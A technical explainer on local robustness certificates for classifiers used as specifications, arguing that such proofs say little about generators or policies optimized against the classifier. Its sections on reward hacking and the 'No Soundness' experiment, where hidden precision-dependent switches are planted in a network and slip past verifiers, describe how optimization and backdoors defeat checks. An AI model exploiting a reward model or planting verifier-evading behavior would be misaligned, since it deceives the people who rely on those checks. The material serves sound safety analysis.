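# Local robustness certificates and policies optimized against the certified classifier

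## Certified classifiers and policies trained against them

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier returns the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one reference input. Researchers developed such proofs in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Developers also train classifiers to recognize acceptable outputs, and then train or select another model to produce outputs that the classifier accepts. People may then cite a certificate for the classifier as evidence that the other model is safe, but it is not obvious how strong that evidence is.

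A publisher wants software to illustrate children's books, so it trains a classifier on pictures that reviewers have labeled suitable or unsuitable. The classifier gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score exceeds 0.5. A second network turns a vector of random numbers, called latent values, into a picture, and the publisher adjusts that network's weights so that its pictures score higher. Before the publisher trains this second network, an engineer proves for most of 10,000 test pictures that no small change to the pixels would change the classifier's decision.

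The publisher's classifier is a *specification classifier*, a learned model whose verdict or score stands in for the *true property* that outputs should have, here suitability for children. An unsuitable picture that the classifier accepts is a *wrongly accepted output*. A *policy* is any system trained or selected to choose outputs or actions that score well. The picture-making network is a *generator*, a policy that maps random latent values to outputs. Its *reachable set* contains everything it can produce now or could come to produce during training.

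### Why a classifier serves as the specification

Nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes a picture suitable for a child. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* about a car that has to brake at stop signs. A formal rule would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign, and if someone could write that rule, machine learning would be unnecessary. They instead propose using a second network, called a "specification network", to detect stop signs. The requirement is then that the driving network must output "decelerate" whenever the specification network detects a stop sign.

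Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. This is sensible when the two networks are trained independently, but it offers less protection when one learns from the other's scores, as the publisher's generator does.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger program, Guaranteed Safe AI, that also has a place for learned specifications. The program has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and may use neural networks as predicates for concepts that are hard to define by hand. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability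 that it fails to. The publisher's arrangement is a simplified instance of this program. Its specification is that the classifier accepts the picture, and it has no world model because the classifier evaluates the picture itself and not what happens after a child sees it.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy for harm may match human judgment well in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimizes for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it applies to has strong optimization or planning abilities.

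In Guaranteed Safe AI, the verifier checks the AI system against the specification. The engineer's proofs are robustness certificates for the publisher's classifier, so they establish a property of the specification and do not involve the generator.

### The pointwise certificate

Write f(x) for the classifier's verdict on input x, and d for a measure of distance between inputs. A *pointwise certificate* with *anchor* x and *certified radius* r is a proof that

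for all x′ with d(x′, x) ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

Many authors call this a local certificate, or local robustness. The terms vary enough to cause mistakes. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses "point-wise certificate" for a bound at a single neighboring point and "regional certificate" for the statement above.

The radius r can only be interpreted together with its distance measure. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), r limits the change to any single pixel value. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), it limits the square root of the summed squared changes. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 2/255 gives a maximum-norm distance of about 0.008 and a Euclidean distance of about 0.43. For discrete inputs, r may limit the number of features that differ.

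A local robustness certificate guarantees that the classifier's verdict stays the same within a given radius of an input, but not that the verdict is correct. If the classifier wrongly accepts the input, it provably accepts everything else within that radius too. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labeling the same way within the radius. The certificate also doesn't keep the classifier's score constant. The score can still rise from 0.6 to 0.95 within the radius, and training can still reward a generator for that increase.

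Anchors usually come from a test set. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why: designers would like to know about every relevant neighborhood, but the set of relevant neighborhoods has no formal description, so they fall back on the test inputs. There is no guarantee for neighborhoods outside that sample. (The requirement that small changes leave the verdict alone at every input is *global robustness*, and its verifiers do not scale to networks of the size that local ones can handle.)

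The *certified region* is the union of the neighborhoods around all certified anchors, and it can be sparse and disconnected. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that even the two closest test images are 0.33 apart in maximum norm, and most images are considerably farther from their nearest neighbor. With a radius of 0.1, no two certified neighborhoods around these images would touch.

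### Bound propagation with branch and bound

One way to obtain a certificate is to propagate a whole neighborhood of inputs through the network at once. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), formulates the task as minimizing the margin over the neighborhood, where the margin is the network's confidence in the anchor's class minus its confidence in another class. If the smallest margin is positive against every other class, the network assigns the anchor's class to every input in the neighborhood.

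The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. It begins with a box that gives each input value a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A network layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. To find the lowest possible result, the method combines positive weights with lower limits and negative weights with upper limits:

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive entries of W and W⁻ only the negative ones. Most of the networks in question then apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values by zero, so the method does the same to both limits. It repeats these steps up to the last layer and reads off a lower limit for the margin.

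A toy network with two inputs illustrates interval propagation and its weakness. The anchor is (0.5, 0.5) and the radius is 0.1, so each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the margin for "accept" is b − 3a − 0.3, which is 0.7 at the anchor. Interval propagation bounds a between 0 and 0.2 and b between 0.8 and 1.2, which gives a lower limit on the margin of 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1. The proof therefore fails, even though no input in the box has a negative margin, because the lower limit combines the largest a with the smallest b and no single input produces both.

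Branch and bound recovers the lost precision by splitting the problem at a neuron whose sign is uncertain, here x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is at most zero, a is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is never below 0.5. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the margin is −2x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.3, which is never below 0.1. The margin is positive in both branches, so the verdict is constant and the certificate holds. Practical verifiers keep splitting until every branch is resolved or time runs out. They combine the splits with linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs and are much tighter than plain intervals. In the toy network, a linear bound reaches 0.1 without any split.

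A verifier may run out of time, because the number of branches can double with each uncertain neuron. Li and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete. A *complete* method always settles the question if given enough time. An *incomplete* method is faster but may fail to certify a neighborhood that is robust, as the intervals did above. A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that the classifier lacks robustness there, unless the verifier also returns a counterexample.

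*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition that shows the current state of the art. The best tools run linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois. One benchmark uses image networks trained to be easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, one such network labels 83.54% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255. For the same architecture trained for a radius of 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%. Across six networks and 60,000 test properties, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second time limit in 2,994 cases. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers.

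Those numbers come from networks far smaller than the models that screen text for chatbots. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, also point out that small balls around a prompt have no clear meaning, since language is discrete. They instead draw boxes around the representations of known toxic prompts in the classifier's last hidden layer, and check only the final scoring step. This step needs no branching, because the lowest possible value before the final squashing function is the sum of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) plus a constant, for weights wᵢ and box limits lᵢ and uᵢ. They tested three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and every box configuration contained a point that the classifier scored as benign. This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than a misclassified prompt would be, because each such point is a vector of activations that the method can't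 convert back to a prompt, and some of these vectors may correspond to no text.

### Randomized smoothing

The other main approach treats the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) constructs a new classifier g from any base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to output when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value in x.

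Suppose there are two classes and f gives the winning verdict with probability at least p, where p exceeds one half. Then g returns the same verdict everywhere within Euclidean distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A narrower vote of p = 0.9 would give 0.64, and an even split gives zero. To convey the scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 leaves room to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

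The proof bounds how far f's vote share can fall when the input moves from x to x + δ, given only its vote share p at x. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the input, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short. Among all base classifiers with vote share p at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its vote share at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with vote share p at x keeps at least this share, so the argument needs no assumption about the network's size or design.

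Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence limit for p. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the confidence limit stays slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Raising σ increases the maximum radius but adds more noise to the input, so accuracy falls. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, their certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0.

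For discrete inputs, Lee and colleagues replace the Gaussian noise with random substitution. Each feature keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise takes another value at random. The certificate then gives the number of features that can change without altering the prediction.

The certificate applies only to g, the majority vote. Training a generator against g takes a lot of compute because every score requires many noisy copies, so an engineer may be tempted to train against f and quote the certificates for g. Those certificates guarantee nothing about f, even at the anchors.

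### Three ways to optimize against a score

The publisher has at least three ways of getting pictures that score well, and they ask different things of the classifier.

If the classifier is differentiable, a generator can be trained by backpropagating through it. The generator G, with weights θ, turns latent values z into an image G(z), and the classifier returns a score s(G(z)). The chain rule gives the effect of each pixel on the score (the pixel gradient), and then the effect of each weight in θ. Each training step changes θ slightly to raise the average score over many draws of z, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Many attackers use the same pixel gradient to look for adversarial examples.

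Reinforcement learning can train a policy against a classifier using only the classifier's scores. The policy produces a sample of outputs, the classifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models do the same with a learned reward model in place of the classifier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual loop, which also includes a penalty that discourages the policy from drifting from a reference model (a soft form of a divergence budget).

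*Best-of-N* draws N outputs from a reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this would be the best possible choice among the N if the score were identical to the true property. With a poor score, it can fail. Suppose one output in a thousand is unsuitable but scores higher than every suitable output. A single draw returns such an output 0.1% of the time. With N = 1,000, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and best-of-N picks an unsuitable output whenever that happens.

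Experiments with reward models support this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarizes a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized policies against a learned reward model and measured the results with a stronger "gold" model. Under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, the gold score rose at first, then fell as optimization continued. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that the policy can move toward a region where the reward model is unreliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for methods that train on preference data directly, without a separate reward model.

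True reward can decline even under light optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) solves a small model exactly, starting from a base policy with a true reward of 0.3085. When the proxy score overrates outputs that are rare at first, optimizing the whole output distribution raises the true reward to about 0.666 before it drops to 0.398. When the proxy's largest error falls on an output that is already common, both that method and best-of-N lower the true reward from the start. None of these studies involves a certified classifier, so they show how optimization affects learned scores in general, but not how much a certificate would help.

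### A policy is not the attacker in the proof

Robustness certificates guard against a specific kind of attack. As Li and colleagues define it, the attacker receives an input x₀ with a known true label and looks for another input, within distance ε of x₀, to which the classifier assigns a different label. A valid certificate for x₀ with a radius larger than ε guarantees that no such input exists.

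The generator has no starting picture, and its training objective doesn't measure distance to a test picture. It succeeds whenever the classifier accepts its output, which doesn't require flipping any verdict. An unsuitable picture far from every anchor can therefore score 0.99 while all of the engineer's certificates remain true. The certificates do restrict the generator near anchors that the classifier rejects, because any picture within the certified radius of such an anchor is also rejected. They don't restrict the search for high scores anywhere else.

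The difference also changes how much inputs from outside the data distribution matter. Xie and colleagues see little value in counterexamples of this kind, because designers do not normally expect a network to process such inputs. That is a reasonable assumption for a camera on a car. It fails when a classifier serves as a training target, because its inputs then come from a policy, and training shifts that policy toward outputs that score well, whether or not they resemble the original data.

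So the publisher can accept all of the engineer's proofs and still know very little about the generator. An output y is in the certified region only if it lies within the certified radius rᵢ of some anchor xᵢ, so that d(y, xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ. The proofs don't establish which of the policy's outputs, if any, meet that condition.

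## Checking whether the policy's outputs fall inside the certified region

An engineer who has the certificates and a sample of the policy's outputs can measure how many of those outputs the certificates cover without rerunning the verifier. Comparing 10,000 small images with 9,000 anchors takes 90 million distance computations, which a GPU can finish in seconds.

### The distance check

The engineer first records what the certificates cover, including the distance measure, the pixel scale (0 to 1 or 0 to 255) and the exact version of the classifier. The version matters because a certificate for a smoothed classifier's majority vote doesn't apply to the underlying network. For each anchor, the engineer also records the certified radius, the classifier's label and the reviewers' label.

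The engineer needs the labels because a classifier's verdict can be certified as stable and still be wrong. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, by Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, tested small networks on 4,800 pictures of traffic signs. At a maximum-norm radius of about 0.003, one network's verdicts were certified and correct for about 75% of the pictures, and certified but wrong for about 1%. An output within that radius of one of those misclassified pictures still counts as inside the certified region.

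The engineer then draws outputs from the policy before it trains against the classifier, at regular checkpoints during training, and at the end. If best-of-N or another filter picks the final output, the sample should contain only outputs that pass the filter, because selection can make rare outputs common. For each output y, the engineer computes

m(y) = minᵢ [d(y, xᵢ) − rᵢ],

where xᵢ is an anchor and rᵢ its certified radius. The output is inside the certified region exactly when m(y) ≤ 0. Looking only at the nearest anchor can give the wrong answer when radii differ. Suppose an output is 0.6 from an anchor with radius 0.5 and 0.9 from an anchor with radius 1.0. It is inside the region because of the more distant anchor.

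For each checkpoint, the engineer reports the share of outputs inside the region, separately for accepted and rejected anchors, along with the median of m(y). The share may be zero at every checkpoint, and then only the median distance shows whether training is moving the policy farther away. Because of sampling error, the true share could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, even if none of 1,000 outputs is inside. Likewise, up to 0.3% of the policy's outputs could be outside even if all 1,000 are inside.

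Running the same calculation on real pictures that are not anchors is a useful comparison. If most of them also fall outside the region, the certificates covered very little before training began, and optimization is not the reason so few of the policy's outputs fall inside it.

The most likely mistake is to mix up norms. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under maximum-norm attacks with certified accuracy at the same numerical radius in the Euclidean norm, and acknowledges that the two describe different sets of inputs. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.05, the Euclidean distance is 2.77. An engineer who compared 0.05 with a certified Euclidean radius of 0.5 would conclude that the changed image is inside the certified region when it is far outside.

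The classifier's score can't replace the distance. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) compared scores with certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found very little correlation. A verifier can also certify an output that is far from the original data. Franco and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, ReLU networks have certifiable neighborhoods around almost any input once it is scaled up far enough. Real images can't be scaled that far because pixel values have a fixed range, but for one of their traffic-sign networks, the verifier still certified more unrelated pictures than traffic signs.

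### What a certified accuracy figure covers

Developers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, instead of listing the certified inputs. Cohen and colleagues used 500 ImageNet pictures, so their certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 corresponds to about 245 certified neighborhoods.

Samples are small because certification takes a lot of compute. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by smoothing takes more than 1,500 GPU hours. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) certifies 500 images from CIFAR-10 and only 100 from ImageNet.

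Certified accuracy doesn't depend on the policy's outputs, so it would be the same for a generator that copied test pictures and for one that produced noise. Even a score of 100% wouldn't help in checking those outputs. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes a two-layer network, with one hidden unit per example, that can reach 100% certified accuracy on a dataset if examples from different classes are far enough apart. It works as a nearest-neighbor classifier, giving each input the class of the most similar stored example. Its certificates are valid, but they provide no evidence that it classifies unfamiliar pictures correctly.

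### Current radii and the distances between real images

Recent results on image benchmarks come from several kinds of certificate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output can't change faster than their input, which is called a Lipschitz bound of 1. If a two-class network gives x a score f(x) whose sign determines the predicted class, that class can't change within a Euclidean distance of |f(x)| from x. This guarantee is deterministic and requires no sampling. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) uses randomized smoothing, with 99.9% confidence per certificate and 500 test images per dataset. The table also includes the maximum-norm result from the 2026 verification competition. All radii are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

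| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.14 | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.42 | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.5 | 61.4% | *Robust Representation Consistency Model* |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 1.0 | 39.2% | *Robust Representation Consistency Model* |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 0.031 | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
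| ImageNet | Euclidean | 0.14 | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 1.0 | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 1.0 | 51.2% | *Robust Representation Consistency Model* |

These radii are small compared with the distances between real pictures. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each picture to the closest training picture of a different class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance from a test picture was 0.220 in maximum norm, about seven times the usual radius of 0.031. In a restricted version of ImageNet, it was 0.224, compared with a usual radius of 0.005.

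Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both correct and robust at radius r on all of the data, so accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Someone checking a policy can also use these distances to see how much space the certificates leave uncovered.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the nearest training picture, in the Euclidean norm, has the correct class for only 35.46% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. For the other 64.54%, the nearest training picture belongs to a different class. No test picture is closer than 2.84 to a training picture of a different class, so these test pictures are at least 2.84 from every training picture. Even if all 50,000 training pictures were certified at radius 1.0, about two thirds of the test pictures would be outside the certified region.

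The same reasoning gives a worse result in maximum norm, where nearest-neighbor accuracy is 18.23%. About 82% of test pictures are at least 0.220 from every training picture. The ideal classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof wouldn't solve this, because it guarantees a radius of only 0.106, half the smallest distance between training pictures of different classes (0.212).

Certified regions can look larger in other norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 75.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0 in the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all values. But Park and colleagues' figures imply that about 60% of test pictures are at an ℓ1 distance of at least 70 from every training picture.

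Most real photographs would fail the distance check, and there is no reason to expect a generator to do better unless it has memorized its training data. At the radii in the table, an output inside the region is nearly a copy of an anchor. The publisher wants new illustrations, so a generator whose outputs passed the check would be of little use.

Training for larger radii has limits. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the training radius with the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the smallest distance between classes. Also, if the classifier labels two anchors differently, their neighborhoods can't overlap, so their radii can't add up to more than the distance between them.

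Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two pictures look alike. Moving a detailed drawing one pixel to the left can change thousands of pixel values by a large amount, even though the drawing looks the same. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) therefore uses LPIPS, a distance between the features that a neural network computes from two images. It trains and certifies its classifier in that feature space, so the certificates hold for LPIPS distances. An engineer whose certificates are in pixel distance can't use LPIPS for the check. Different classes can also be far apart in feature space, as *OCCAM* (2024) found for Tiny ImageNet with features from three networks.

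### Distances for text and action sequences

Text has no obvious counterpart to pixel distance. One option is to count the positions at which two texts have different tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model processes). This count suits certificates that allow a limited number of substitutions, like those of Lee and colleagues. But if a policy adds one word to the beginning of an anchor, every later word moves by one position, and the two texts may then differ at every position.

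Edit distance solves this by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so the added word counts as only one edit. Neither measure reflects meaning. "The berries are not safe to eat" becomes "The berries are now safe to eat" with one substitution, while "This fruit will make you ill" gives nearly the same warning but is many edits away. If the berries are poisonous, a classifier that screens advice for safety should reject the version with "now". A classifier with a valid certificate for one substitution around the original warning gives the "not" and "now" versions the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them, so a larger certified radius can be a sign of a worse text classifier.

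Long replies cause another problem. If a certificate allows five substitutions around a 200-word reply, any text it covers shares at least 195 words with that reply, in the same positions. A chatbot answering a new question will almost never produce such a text. A check based on substitutions or edits will therefore usually find almost no outputs inside the certified region, even for a policy that nobody has optimized against the classifier.

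Embedding distance compares vectors that a neural network computes from the texts, so a paraphrase can be close to the original. The distance doesn't reflect differences that the network ignores, so it will be small between a warning and its opposite if the network assigns them similar vectors. The certificate must also apply in the vector space where the distance is measured. Kezins and colleagues' boxes, for example, are in the classifier's last hidden layer, so the engineer would run each output through the classifier and test whether its activations fall inside a box. A text inside a certified box gets the certified verdict, but it may not resemble the text at the center. A policy trained against the classifier could learn to exploit this by producing such texts.

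Measuring the distance between action sequences raises similar problems. Suppose a policy steers a delivery robot by choosing an angle every tenth of a second. The largest difference between two sequences at any single step doesn't show how errors add up. A constant difference of one degree in heading puts the robot about 1.7 meters off course after 100 meters. Averaging over all steps can hide one dangerous swerve. Some measures stretch or compress time before comparing sequences. This is useful when one robot only moves more slowly than the other, but it may make braking a second too late count as a small change.

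The same actions can also be safe in an empty corridor and harmful in a crowded one. The engineer could instead compare the positions the robot passes through, but this requires a model of how actions affect positions. Errors in that model affect the check, and the certificate doesn't cover them.

### Rounding errors and deployed classifiers

An output inside the certified region is guaranteed to get the same label as its anchor only if the computed radius is correct and the running classifier behaves like the one the verifier analyzed. Limited numerical precision can undermine both conditions.

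Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for altered inputs that change the classifier's verdict within a certified radius. For neural networks, they moved MNIST digits toward the decision boundary in tiny steps until the verdict changed. They then tested whether a verifier would certify a neighborhood just large enough to include the altered digit, which a correct verifier should never do. β-CROWN, a verification method used in α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 cases (2.6%) for a network with a single hidden node. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 15.83% of cases for an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden nodes.

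Some of these failures may come from rounding in the measured distance rather than from the certificate. Jin and colleagues could separate the two for linear classifiers because a simple formula gives the exact radius. They found violations for up to 23.24% of test digits when they measured distance with ordinary arithmetic, but for at most 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance.

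The errors can be tiny, in the thirteenth decimal place for one digit, so they matter for outputs that the check places just inside the boundary but not for a generator whose outputs are several units from every anchor. Jin and colleagues warn that subtracting a small fixed margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations and can become very large for extreme inputs. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In their test on random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

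Deployment can cause larger differences. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, gave an MNIST classifier hidden behavior that depends on the computer's arithmetic. One planted neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down. The network uses the result to switch between normal and wrong answers, and switching to wrong answers lowers its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

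Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test digits. All eight missed a switch that depended on precision and another that depended on an unusual order of addition, but they detected a simpler switch based on the order of addition. On a graphics processor, the network with this switch had 0.11% accuracy when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten, which shows how easily such behavior can appear.

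Someone has to plant these switches deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary classifiers fail this way. It is most relevant to a publisher who downloads a classifier from an untrusted source. But even an honest developer may convert a classifier to lower precision to speed up training, and the original's certificates don't automatically apply to the converted version. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation can be reliable for a deployed network if the deployment always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the deployment.

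### Variation across training seeds

A certificate applies to one set of weights. Developers often retrain a classifier with the same data and settings, and may expect the new version to be about as robust as the old one. Le and Cao (2026) tested this expectation in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test pictures per network, with a limit of five minutes per picture.

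The MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a maximum-norm radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the pictures on average, but the standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points, with an average of 39.1%.

Choosing the seed with the most certificates doesn't reliably solve the problem. Le and Cao split the 100 pictures into two halves and compared how many certificates each network had in each half. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 for MNIST but was only 0.311 for the Mars pictures at one radius, so a Mars network that did well on one half could do much worse on the other.

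Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained specifically for certification may vary less. Some of the variation may come from the time limit, since a picture counts as uncertified if the verifier reaches no result in five minutes, even if the network is robust there. The results still give reason to be cautious about small differences between published figures. Le and Cao list eleven papers, including *LipNeXt*, that report improvements of up to 9.85 points without confidence intervals.

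A correct certificate still holds for the particular network it covers. But if the publisher retrains its classifier, the old list of anchors and radii no longer applies, and the engineer has to certify the anchors again before repeating the distance check.

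## What the certificates imply about outputs outside that region

Most of a policy's outputs will probably fail the distance check, and the certificates alone imply nothing about a picture outside every certified neighborhood. The classifier may reject such a picture, accept it or give it the highest score of all, and the engineer's proofs are valid in each case.

### A proof that any outside output could score highest

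Let s(x) be the classifier's score for picture x, C the certified region, and y any reachable output outside C. The claim is that some other continuous score function matches s on C but gives y the highest score.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so s has a lowest value A and a highest value B. Let T be any number above both B and the acceptance threshold. The certified region consists of finitely many neighborhoods that include their own boundaries, so y lies at some distance δ > 0 from it. (For the pixel norms, δ is the margin m(y) from the distance check.) Define

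s*(x) = max[s(x), T − (T − A) · d(x, y)/δ].

The second term is a cone that has height T at its tip, y, and falls to A at distance δ. Every x in C is at least δ away from y, so the cone is no higher than A there, and s*(x) = s(x). At y the cone is higher than every value of s, so s*(y) = T. At every other point both terms are below T. The new score is therefore continuous, equals s on the certified region, and reaches its maximum only at y.

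The certificates alone cannot establish that the best-scoring output has a property such as suitability for children. Each certificate concerns only the verdicts inside one neighborhood, where s and s* are identical, so every certificate for s is also true of s*. The best-scoring output of s* is y, and the proof works for any y outside C, including the least suitable picture that the generator can produce.

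Additional ordinary testing doesn't close the gap. If the engineer also checks the scores of a million other pictures, a narrower cone around y avoids all of them. Knowing that the classifier is a neural network doesn't close the gap either. If s is a ReLU network and d is the maximum norm, adding a few neurons is enough to compute s*, because ReLU functions can express absolute values and maxima.

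The proof assumes that the engineer has only a list of certificates, but some methods establish more. For example, Hu and colleagues' networks limit how fast the score can change anywhere, which rules out a very steep cone. Even with that limit, the classifier could accept an unsuitable picture just outside the neighborhood of a rejected anchor, because the certified radius is the distance at which the score could first reach the threshold.

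### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that outputs are numbers between −2 and 10 instead of pictures. An output x has the true property if |x − 1| < 1, so the good outputs are those between 0 and 2. The classifier accepts x when

s(x) = max(1 − |x − 1|, (x − 4)/2)

is above 0. The first part is a peak at x = 1 that matches the true property exactly. The second part is a ramp that crosses zero at x = 4 and keeps rising.

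The engineer certifies two anchors, x = 1 and x = 3, with a radius of 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1.5 the score is never below 0.5, so the classifier accepts everything there. Between 2.5 and 3.5 the score is never above −0.25, so it rejects everything there. Both certificates are valid and both classifications are correct, so the certified accuracy is 100%.

| x | Score | Verdict | Has the true property | In the certified region |
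|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Accept | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | Reject | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5 | Accept | No | No |
| 10 | 3 | Accept | No | No |

The classifier wrongly accepts every output above 4, including x = 10, which has the highest score on the whole range, 3. Larger radii at the same anchors wouldn't help, because the largest valid ones cover only the numbers from just above 0 up to 4.

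Without the ramp, the score is 1 − |x − 1|. The same two certificates hold with the same radii, but this classifier accepts exactly the right outputs, and its highest score is at x = 1. An engineer who had only the certificates couldn't tell which of the two classifiers the policy was optimizing.

Whether a policy reaches x = 10 depends on how it searches. Gradient ascent from x = 1 stays there, because the score falls in both directions. Gradient ascent climbs the ramp to 10 from any starting point above 8/3, including x = 3, an anchor that the classifier provably rejects.

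Best-of-N shows the effect of search strength more gradually. Suppose the reference policy draws x from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. To beat the good outputs, a wrongly accepted one needs a score above 1, so x must exceed 6, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. The chance that best-of-N returns such an output is about 0.03% with N = 1,000 and about 94% with N = 10 million. The classifier and its certificates are the same in both cases, so the publisher's protection comes from the small N and is lost if someone increases N enough.

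### Relying on generalization

One can reasonably object that the publisher's classifier is very unlikely to resemble s*, because training does not attach a cone to a classifier. Training is more likely to produce some functions than others, and a network that labels thousands of pictures correctly usually labels similar new pictures correctly too.

That may be true, but the publisher is then relying on generalization rather than a proof. This requires separate evidence about the kind of outputs the policy produces.

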